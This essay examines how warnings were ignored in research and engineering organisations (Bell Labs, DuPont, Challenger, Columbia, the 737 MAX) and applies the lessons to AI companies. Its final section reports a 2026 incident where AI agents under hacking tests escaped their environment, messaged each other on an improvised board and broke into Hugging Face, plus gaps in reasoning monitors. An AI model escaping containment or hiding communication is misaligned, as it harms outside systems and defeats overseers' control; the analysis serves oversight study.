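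In April 2002 a small group of Bell Labs researchers took their suspicions to Lydia Sohn, a Princeton physicist who had once worked at the laboratory. Sohn and Paul McEuen of Cornell found identical graphs illustrating different experiments. They informed the journals and Bell Labs managers on 10 May, according to *Engineering Ethics*. Before the end of the month, management had appointed a committee to investigate. Malcolm Beasley of Stanford chaired it, and only one of its five members still worked at Bell Labs.

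*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations against Schön and found misconduct in 16. Another six were troubling but unproven, and two had no clear connection with a publication. Schön had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. He had deleted almost all his raw data, supposedly because his computer was full. In one paper, two curves were presented as different measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. The committee cleared his coauthors of misconduct. It left open whether the most senior of them, Bertram Batlogg, should have demanded more proof of such extraordinary claims.

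Bell Labs fired Schön immediately and published the report. The laboratory settled the matter less than five months after outsiders showed its managers duplicate graphs. The evidence from its own staff had mostly been failed replications, which in this field could simply mean that Schön was better at making samples. *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (Goodstein, 2002) points out that Bell Labs had no formal policy on research misconduct, so staff also had nowhere obvious to report suspected fraud.

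Brinkman, who was in charge of physical science research until the autumn of 2001, denied that corporate pressure had caused the fraud. He argued that Schön did almost all the work in Germany while waiting for a visa, and that managers were too busy with applied research to press him for anything. He conceded that neglect would be a fairer charge. Brinkman was defending his own record, but the dates partly support him. Garisto (2022), retelling Reich's reporting in *September 2002*, writes that Schön began manipulating data with his first experiments at Bell Labs. Those experiments took place in the late 1990s, when Lucent was booming.

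The financial crisis better explains how long the fraud lasted. Managers dealing with layoffs and yet another spin-off had reason to value a scientist who made basic research look worth paying for. But Bell Labs' tradition of independence, which had served it so well, also helped Schön, because nobody thought it strange for a researcher to work alone and answer few questions.

### When research threatened the product

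Lucent would have gained if Schön had been right. Scientists at DuPont, Ethyl, Philip Morris and Exxon, however, studied harms from products their funders sold, so the funders stood to lose if the scientists were right.

In the early 1930s the pathologist Wilhelm Hueper warned DuPont that benzidine and beta-naphthylamine, two substances used at its New Jersey dye works, had been linked to bladder cancer in Europe. DuPont soon found more than twenty cases among its workers. In 1935 it opened the Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology, where it employed Hueper. He gave dogs beta-naphthylamine for many months until they developed bladder tumours. A laboratory with short-term funding could hardly have done this experiment.

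Hueper described his inspection of the works in an unpublished autobiography. The first building was remarkably clean, and a foreman told him the staff had spent the night cleaning it for his visit. He asked to see the benzidine building straight away and found powder on the loading platform and window ledges. He reported this to Irénée du Pont, a senior member of the owning family, received no answer and never got into the works again. DuPont dismissed him in 1937 and, by his account, later threatened to sue him over publishing his research. The dog study still appeared in 1938, but DuPont made beta-naphthylamine until 1955, more than twenty years after his first warning.

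DuPont's medical director published a paper on the workers' tumours in 1936, so the company did not keep the danger entirely secret. Its managers decided who could enter the plant and whether production continued, and Hueper could only write memos about these decisions. The account of the inspection rests on the word of Hueper, whom DuPont had fired.

The leaded petrol industry had a more accommodating scientist in Robert Kehoe. In October 1924 five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Kehoe became medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. The university could publish his findings only after sending the manuscripts to the donors for comment, and it needed their permission to reveal confidential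 information.

Kehoe published a great deal, arguing that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a certain level. For about forty years his laboratory produced most of the evidence on leaded petrol, and he expected critics to prove harm before anyone restricted it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no such ties to Ethyl, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The level Kehoe thought was natural was already heavy contamination. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996, over seventy years after the refinery deaths.

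Ethyl paid Kehoe, who sincerely held a view convenient to the company, for so long that other researchers had little data with which to contradict him. This long-term funding prolonged the mistake without anyone having to suppress his findings.

The tobacco company Philip Morris suppressed a finding by its own researchers. It hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to look for a substitute that would affect the brain like nicotine without straining the heart. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele showed that rats would press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it. Smokers and their families were suing cigarette makers at the time, and the paper could have helped their cases.

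Philip Morris closed the laboratory in 1984. Confidentiality agreements kept the two scientists quiet until April 1994, when the company released them and they testified to Congress. The journal had accepted the paper eleven years earlier. Two weeks before DeNoble's testimony, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told the same subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Philip Morris maintained that the rat study did not prove addiction. The public lost less from the delay than it might have, because the US Surgeon General had concluded from other evidence in 1988 that nicotine was addictive.

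Scientists at the oil company Exxon could publish their work and often did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected the projections that company scientists recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83% of the projections accurately predicted later warming, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, about the same as independent scientists did. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that such projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

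Exxon replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and pointed out that a New York judge rejected a claim in 2019 that it had misled investors. That case concerned how the company accounted for the future cost of climate rules, so the ruling does not settle whether Exxon misled the public about the science. Exxon's published papers are a better defence against a charge of secrecy, because anyone could read them from the early 1980s. Many of the internal documents became widely known only when journalists reported on them in 2015, up to 38 years after they were written. The scientists' freedom to publish did not oblige executives to repeat their findings.

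### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

DuPont behaved differently over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs would destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed this but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

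On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere. DuPont employed an atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, who could explain the results to its managers. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

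The new evidence is by far the best explanation for the timing, since little else changed in those nine days. But DuPont could afford to respond so quickly for other reasons. Governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve CFC production by the end of the century, so the business was going to shrink anyway. DuPont was also developing substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell in quantity only if the rules restricted every producer. CFCs brought in about 2% of the company's revenue, whereas Philip Morris depended on cigarettes for most of its profits.

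Fourteen years passed between the first warning and the decision. Some of that delay was reasonable, because official estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell in the early 1980s before measurements showed how serious it was. But DuPont also cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. The prospect of regulation thus helped determine whether the company would have an alternative ready when the evidence became overwhelming.

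### Time to work and a reason to keep quiet

Funding affects warnings in two ways. It determines how long researchers can work, and so whether they find harms that take years to appear. It also determines whether the people paying for the research would profit if nobody else learned of a harm it found.

Suppose a laboratory with a short horizon has a 30% chance of finding a certain hazard, and one with a long horizon has an 80% chance. Suppose also that a funder with nothing to lose discloses 90% of such findings, while one that profits from silence discloses 20%. These invented figures give the following chances that the public learns of the hazard from the laboratory:

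| | Funder has nothing to lose | Funder profits from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 27% | 6% |
| Long horizon | 72% | 16% |

Industrial laboratories handle inconvenient findings better when their funders are patient, but it matters more that the funder does not profit from silence. AT&T had nothing to lose from most of what Bell Labs discovered about semiconductors, which is one reason Bell Labs' openness is a poor guide to how a company treats bad news about its main product. An AI company whose investors can wait ten years may still sell the model its safety team is testing, which gives it a reason to keep bad results quiet.

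The table leaves out what a company does with a finding that it keeps to itself. The company might make the product safer, which would benefit workers or customers even though outsiders learn nothing. DuPont, for example, could have responded to Hueper's experiments on dogs by enclosing its machinery without saying anything publicly. The table also treats findings as plainly true or false, but a funder can get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to support, as Kehoe's career shows.

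### Why the known cases are mostly bad ones

Historians know so much about tobacco research because lawsuits forced companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. Lawsuits over lead have also made company records public. Other cases are known because a scientist wrote a memoir or a congressional committee held hearings. If a laboratory's managers read a worrying report and dropped the product before anyone fell ill, there were no injured customers to sue, and the laboratory's files were probably thrown away.

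This can distort the record severely. Suppose 100 company laboratories each find a hazard, and managers heed 80 of the findings and suppress 20. If lawsuits expose half of the suppressed findings and historians learn of two that were heeded, the record will contain ten suppressed findings and two heeded ones. A reader would conclude that companies suppress 83% of such findings, when the true figure is 20%.

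Lawyers also choose the documents that help their clients, so a damning memo may become famous while the record of the meeting that responded to it stays unpublished. Accounts of DuPont's decision on CFCs have the opposite bias, because the company had good reason to publicize it. The cases show that a well-funded laboratory with years to work can have its findings buried or ignored, but not how often that happens. Measuring that would require a list of laboratories chosen before anyone knew how they had behaved, and access to all their files.

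## What accident inquiries found about schedules and publicity

Official accident inquiries can see more of the files than historians of industrial laboratories do, because they can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and hear several people describe the same meeting. One of the most thorough was the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle and the seven people aboard on 28 January 1986. It questioned the main participants in an argument about the launch that had taken place the night before.

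### The night before the launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. Morton Thiokol in Utah made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the launch site in Florida was about 26°F (−3 °C) at the planned launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12 °C), and on that flight more soot had blown past the first O-ring than on any other. Cold rubber is stiffer and may seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

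At 8:45 that evening, Florida time, the engineers presented their charts to Marshall managers by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's programme manager, for his view, and Kilminster would not recommend a launch either. Mulloy then disputed the engineers' reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later accepted that he might have said a 53-degree rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

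Someone pointed out that soot had also blown past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more soot, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The engineers had a stronger case than they realized. They compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched in both warm and cold weather, and left out the undamaged flights, which had all launched in warm weather. Among all earlier flights, O-rings had been damaged on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

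Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

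Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he was instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and he couldn't. Because Boisjoly's evidence was thin, this reversal was enough to decide the matter. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, though he had an obvious reason to play down their effect.

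### Who never heard about it

NASA approved launches in four steps. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their equipment, project managers such as Mulloy reviewed it, and the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and then an associate administrator, Jesse Moore, gave the final approvals. The concerns about the O-rings did not get past the second step. A deputy had suggested warning Aldrich early in the evening, but Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. and discussed ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

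Mulloy argued in his defence that his level had resolved the issue, and that project managers settled many problems without troubling Aldrich. But Marshall had also kept the history of the problem from reaching higher levels. It had formally restricted launches in 1985 because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about either the restriction or the waivers. Aldrich also found that Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies from one flight to the next never included it.

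No secrecy rule kept these facts from Aldrich. A second inquiry, by the House Committee on Science and Technology, doubted that missing information was the main problem. Its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that news of the faulty joints had reached every level of shuttle management, including through a detailed briefing at headquarters. Managers had failed to grasp how serious the problem was, and NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month repair programme. The committee also complained that NASA circulated too much information without indicating what mattered. An AI company that sends everyone every test result could bury a warning in the same way.

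Some of the warnings came years before the accident. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, reports that two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, wrote in January 1978 that the joint needed a redesign to prevent "catastrophic failure". Managers gave more weight to a series of successful test firings. In 1980 a review panel asked for firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, but NASA did not run them before the first shuttle flight. Ray later said that communication at Marshall was very good and that he felt at ease telephoning anybody. He raised his concern repeatedly but did not get the joint redesigned.

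### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a way to make space travel routine and cheap, which required frequent flights. An early plan was for one a week, and in 1985 the agency published a target of 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985, and the Rogers Commission found that even this rate strained the system. NASA had postponed buying spare parts to save money, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Some staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before another shuttle's planned lift-off.

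The schedule also left no time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held its main review of Challenger's readiness on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found more O-ring erosion. AI companies take a similar risk if they approve a new model before investigating what went wrong with the last one.

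The two inquiries differed on how much the schedule mattered. The commission wrote that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The House committee said that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. This admission is more credible because Congress rarely has a reason to exaggerate its own share of the blame.

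Challenger also carried Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher whom NASA had chosen from more than 11,000 applicants and promoted heavily. After the accident, newspapers reported a rumour that someone had wanted the shuttle in orbit before President Reagan's State of the Union speech that evening, so that he could talk to the crew. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision, and all of them swore that nobody outside had intervened. Its investigators found no plan for a call during the speech, and NASA did not schedule such calls in the first 48 hours of a flight.

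This is good evidence that nobody at the White House ordered a launch. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of publicity, because Mulloy and Hardy could know without a call from the White House that the country was watching a flight NASA had already postponed several times. The commission's chapter on schedule pressure did not examine the attention on McAuliffe, so its effect on the decision remains unknown. NASA's published target is a better-documented case of publicity pressure, since the agency had told the public and its customers what to expect.

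Politics affected preparations too. In 1985 NASA added a senator to one crew and a congressman to another at short notice. A late addition to the flight before Challenger forced NASA to move an engineer from the Hughes company onto Challenger, where he died. A manager at the Johnson Space Center told the commission that staff had complained that late changes distracted them, but that the political advantages outweighed their objections.

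### Whether anyone knowingly gambled

Diane Vaughan, whose concept of the normalization of deviance came out of the Challenger case, recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that the three most controversial alleged rule violations, which she had picked to study closely, complied fully with NASA's rules. She had chosen the case as an example of organizational misconduct because she assumed, like many readers of the commission's report, that managers under pressure had broken rules and gambled with the crew's lives. She threw out that hypothesis when she discovered the compliance in the 13th month of her research. She then reconstructed nine years of decisions about the boosters, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

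Vaughan concluded that the accident was a mistake and not misconduct. Engineers and managers had analysed the O-ring damage by accepted procedures and judged it tolerable, partly because they expected the second ring to back up the first. The commission gave a similar history of the joint, in which managers failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The two accounts differ mainly on what the managers believed. *The Challenger Accident* also argues that managers sincerely thought the joints were safe and that the inquiries judged them with hindsight, although it relies heavily on the managers' own accounts.

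The sociologist Peter Meiksins found most of this persuasive, but in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997) he objected that following the rules does not prove good faith, because people can also use rules to cover misconduct. He added that Vaughan had limited access to events inside Thiokol. Its engineers had made a very unusual recommendation without hard data, which suggests they had been more worried than the earlier paperwork implied. Meiksins also thought that the contractor's dependence on NASA deserved more attention. The House committee, unlike Vaughan, suspected that Reinartz broke the rules on the last night when he failed to report the teleconference to Moore.

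Vaughan's explanation works better for Marshall than for Thiokol. Marshall's managers had little to gain from a launch they expected to fail, and Hardy had said he would accept a refusal. At Thiokol, four managers heard their own engineers explain why this launch was unlike the earlier ones, then dropped that advice within half an hour. The displeasure of a major customer can explain this reversal, but years of getting used to O-ring damage cannot. The managers may still have convinced themselves that the launch was safe.

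This dispute affects what might prevent the next accident. Threatening managers with punishment could deter a knowing gamble, but Vaughan argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that deterrence fails once people see a danger as normal, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong. On either account, the pressure to fly made it harder for a warning to stop the launch.

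### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to Vaughan's *NASA Revisited*, managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only need repair after landing. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

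The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that managers had looked for a formal requirement for the pictures and cancelled the request when they found none. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email that warned of grave hazards and mentioned the NASA posters telling staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures.

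Before the Columbia accident, the pressure on NASA came from a deadline rather than the pace of flights, with only five shuttle flights in 2002 compared with nine in 1985. After large cost overruns on the International Space Station, NASA had promised to launch a particular section of it by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that day. Treating foam as a safety problem could have grounded the fleet and made the deadline impossible to meet. After a large piece of foam came off during a launch in October 2002, NASA flew the next two missions, the second of them Columbia's, without first explaining why the foam had come off.

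After 1986 NASA redesigned the joint and created a new safety office, and 87 missions came home safely. The O-ring lesson lasted because engineers built it into the boosters. The broader lesson was to investigate unexplained damage before flying again, which required managers to accept a new delay each time something odd happened. The safety office was poorly placed to insist on these delays because, the board found, safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

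In the eighth chapter of its report, the board argued that the same culture of production pressure and deference to hierarchy had lasted from Challenger to Columbia. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, so it offers less independent support for her theory than it may seem to. Some NASA staff recognized themselves in it. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), Vaughan remembers a woman at a NASA lunch who burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

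### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient airliner from Airbus. Designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more, so Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

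Boeing wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a variant of the old 737 so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Any engineer who described MCAS as a major new system therefore risked costing Boeing a large sum of money. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed to the good record of a similar system on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

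The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, and FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns.

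Boeing surveyed employees in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is unusually good evidence because Boeing collected it before anyone knew that the aircraft would crash. But the investigation did not compare the figures with those from manufacturers whose new aircraft turned out to be safe, so it is hard to tell whether 39% is unusual.

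Concealment also makes the MAX a poor match for Vaughan's theory, in which people sincerely believe they are acting properly. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Boeing was rich and had decades of experience when it chose the design, but it still hurried because a rival was taking its customers.

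### Carrying the cases over to AI

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI companies are repeating these failures. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX, and identify four mechanisms that they also see in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The strength of the evidence varies by mechanism.

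| Mechanism | Main older example | What Barkett and colleagues cite about AI | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger | Writing on AI races and national AI strategies | Companies and countries compete hard. It does not document how a company decided on a release. |
| False assurance | Challenger | Flaws in standard tests, and OpenAI's report on AI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 | Tests and containment can fail. Whether earlier luck had made staff careless is a separate question. |
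| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers who resigned in public | Some staff felt overruled, which is different from managers never hearing the warning. |
| Weak outside oversight | 737 MAX | The companies' own safety policies | Companies write, apply and enforce many of their own rules. |

The claim about oversight is the best supported, since anyone can read the policies. But "erosion" is a strange word for it, because the FAA was an established regulator that came to rely too much on Boeing, whereas AI companies developed without an equivalent regulator.

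Barkett and colleagues make their boldest claim about production pressure, writing that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Their evidence for the shift at NASA is sworn testimony from Lund, who experienced it. For AI they cite four works, three of which date from between 2014 and 2018, before the current competition over AI products began. One of these is the mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The claim may well be true, but establishing it would take records or witnesses from a release decision.

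Barkett and colleagues write that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". They accept that companies learning under difficult conditions would also have resignations and revise their safety policies. They propose checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or rivals' moves, which would suggest that standards are slipping. This is a sensible test, though a rival's new model often brings new safety information. The people who rate each change as stricter or looser should also not know what competitors were doing at the time.

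Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think the AI industry has failed to learn from disasters. Organizations misjudge risks, reward growth over caution, rush constantly, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave operators to take the blame. For each lesson, a table compares older disasters with current AI practices. The AI entries include safety reviews that cannot veto a release and harmful findings that pass through lawyers and public relations staff. The table gives no sources for these entries and names no companies.

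The paper's text has better evidence, but most of it concerns other kinds of technology. One example is software that underestimated Black patients' medical needs because it used past spending as a measure of illness. Another is Meta, Facebook's owner. A senior executive there named a conference room "Only Good News", and Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company had ignored research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. These cases show that a technology company can disregard its own researchers. They are weaker evidence about how a laboratory decides whether to release a frontier model, because the staff, hazards and customers are different.

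Both papers are therefore more useful as lists of what to look for inside AI companies than as evidence of what happens there. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have an advantage over NASA and Boeing because they employ many people who have studied these failures.

### Projects that did not fail

Every inquiry described here began because something had gone wrong, which limits what we can learn from it about schedules. Suppose two industries each have 1,000 projects and ten disasters, and investigators in both find heavy schedule pressure behind nine of the ten.

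Two hypothetical industries each ran 1,000 projects, and ten failed in each, nine of them under heavy pressure. In the first industry, 900 projects were under heavy pressure, so the failure rate was 1% with or without it. In the second, only 300 were, so the failure rate was 3% under heavy pressure and about 0.14% without it, a 21-fold difference. Someone who read only the ten accident reports from either industry could not tell whether pressure had raised the risk. Thiokol's engineers made the same error of looking only at the bad cases on the night before the Challenger launch, when they compared damaged O-rings with one another and left out the flights that had come back undamaged.

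Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them well, and they say the cases do not show how often such drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to health care. If it is that common, most organizations with the problem must get through most years without a disaster, so finding it at an AI company would be little help in predicting how soon one will happen.

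Testimony can partly make up for the missing comparisons. Lund's account of how the burden of proof changed is direct evidence that Marshall's reaction affected his judgement that night, even if many other contractors had withstood similar pressure, but it cannot show how often such pressure changes a decision. Vaughan went further than the official inquiries by studying years of decisions that had turned out well. People at NASA had reasoned in much the same way before the safe flights as before the fatal one, so an observer could not have predicted from their reasoning alone which launch would fail.

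Kroll and colleagues point out that large internet companies are under constant pressure to launch new features, yet keep their services running very reliably, partly because managers agree in advance on how much disruption will delay a launch. An outage costs these companies money immediately, whereas harm from an AI model may fall on other people much later. To learn whether deadlines have the same effect on AI safety, researchers would need records of how companies handled warnings before releases that went well, which companies seldom publish.

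## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026 OpenAI published a partial record of a test that had gone badly wrong. The month before, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had come across related behaviour three times in the preceding six weeks. Months earlier, two employees had also complained to executives about how OpenAI monitored models under test. Outsiders can therefore trace how several warnings travelled inside OpenAI, although they depend heavily on what the company chose to publish.

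### Who knew what

The dates below come from a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer technical report, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | That team |
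| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. | Responders and on-call staff |
| 5 July | Agents' activity had caused an outage. Responders found signs of unauthorized access and began repairs. | Incident leaders, apparently unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. | Incident leaders, still apparently unaware of the message board |
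| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. | Nobody at OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. | Security staff, who had not yet connected it with Hugging Face |
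| 20–21 July | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face. It disclosed its role publicly the next day. | Both companies, then the public |

According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for dealing with the 5 July incident. This could mean that nobody told them, or that they were told but didn't see why it mattered. Their reported ignorance is harder to understand given the technical report, which shows that responders had found the message board on 27 June, eight days before the incident. The information therefore seems to have been lost among the people who handle security alerts, as well as between them and the team that saw the agents in May. The blog post does not mention the 27 June alert.

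The decision to let the test run may have seemed reasonable that evening, though it looks terrible in hindsight. The agents were taking a hacking test, so staff would have expected some suspicious activity. If staff had received fifty such alerts that month and the other forty-nine had been harmless, the decision was an ordinary mistake.

Combining the signals could have changed the decision. Suppose that before any signal arrived, the chance that agents were seriously out of control was 2%, and that each signal was five times as likely if they were than if they weren't. Someone who knew of one signal would put the chance at about 9%, someone who knew of two at 34%, and someone who knew of all three at 72%. If it takes more than 50% to stop a test, three groups that each knew of one signal could each reasonably let it continue, while someone who knew of all three would have stopped it. The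 real signals were weaker combined evidence than this, because they all concerned similar behaviour by related agents, but they would still have shown that the behaviour was persisting.

By 5 July OpenAI had clear evidence of unauthorized access. It repaired the weaknesses it had found without finding out why the agents kept looking for them, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that it did not yet understand the wider implications. NASA similarly flew two more shuttle missions before explaining why foam had come off during an earlier one.

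If the team's observation in May had prompted an investigation, OpenAI might have corrected the training. By July, the company was mostly trying to contain a model that had already learned to get around restrictions. OpenAI later found that unauthorized messages between agents had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had in some cases rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

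OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. Both refer to "the benefit of hindsight", but the blog post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

### The emails to executives

A still earlier warning became public on 29 September. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The reporters had seen the messages.

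*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relayed more of the newspaper's reporting. The two employees said OpenAI took no extra precautions in response to their emails. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, and does not seem to have disputed that the emails existed.

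The two employees raised their concern with people who could have acted on it. According to the newspaper, the executives did not heed it. A release date is a reason to hurry, but it does not address the claim that monitoring is inadequate. The executives may have discussed the matter more carefully elsewhere, and the newspaper may have left out qualifications when it paraphrased the email. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone punished the employees for writing.

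Their complaint resembles a gap that OpenAI later admitted. The company already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with AI coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

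That calculation overstates how well the software would have done at the time, because OpenAI had since improved it using what it learned from the breach. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they had let a test continue after the June alert. It is unclear whether the two employees were asking for this kind of monitoring. If they were, OpenAI could have met their request by extending a tool it already had. That would have required some computing power and perhaps some time, a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release.

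### What the outside investigators could examine

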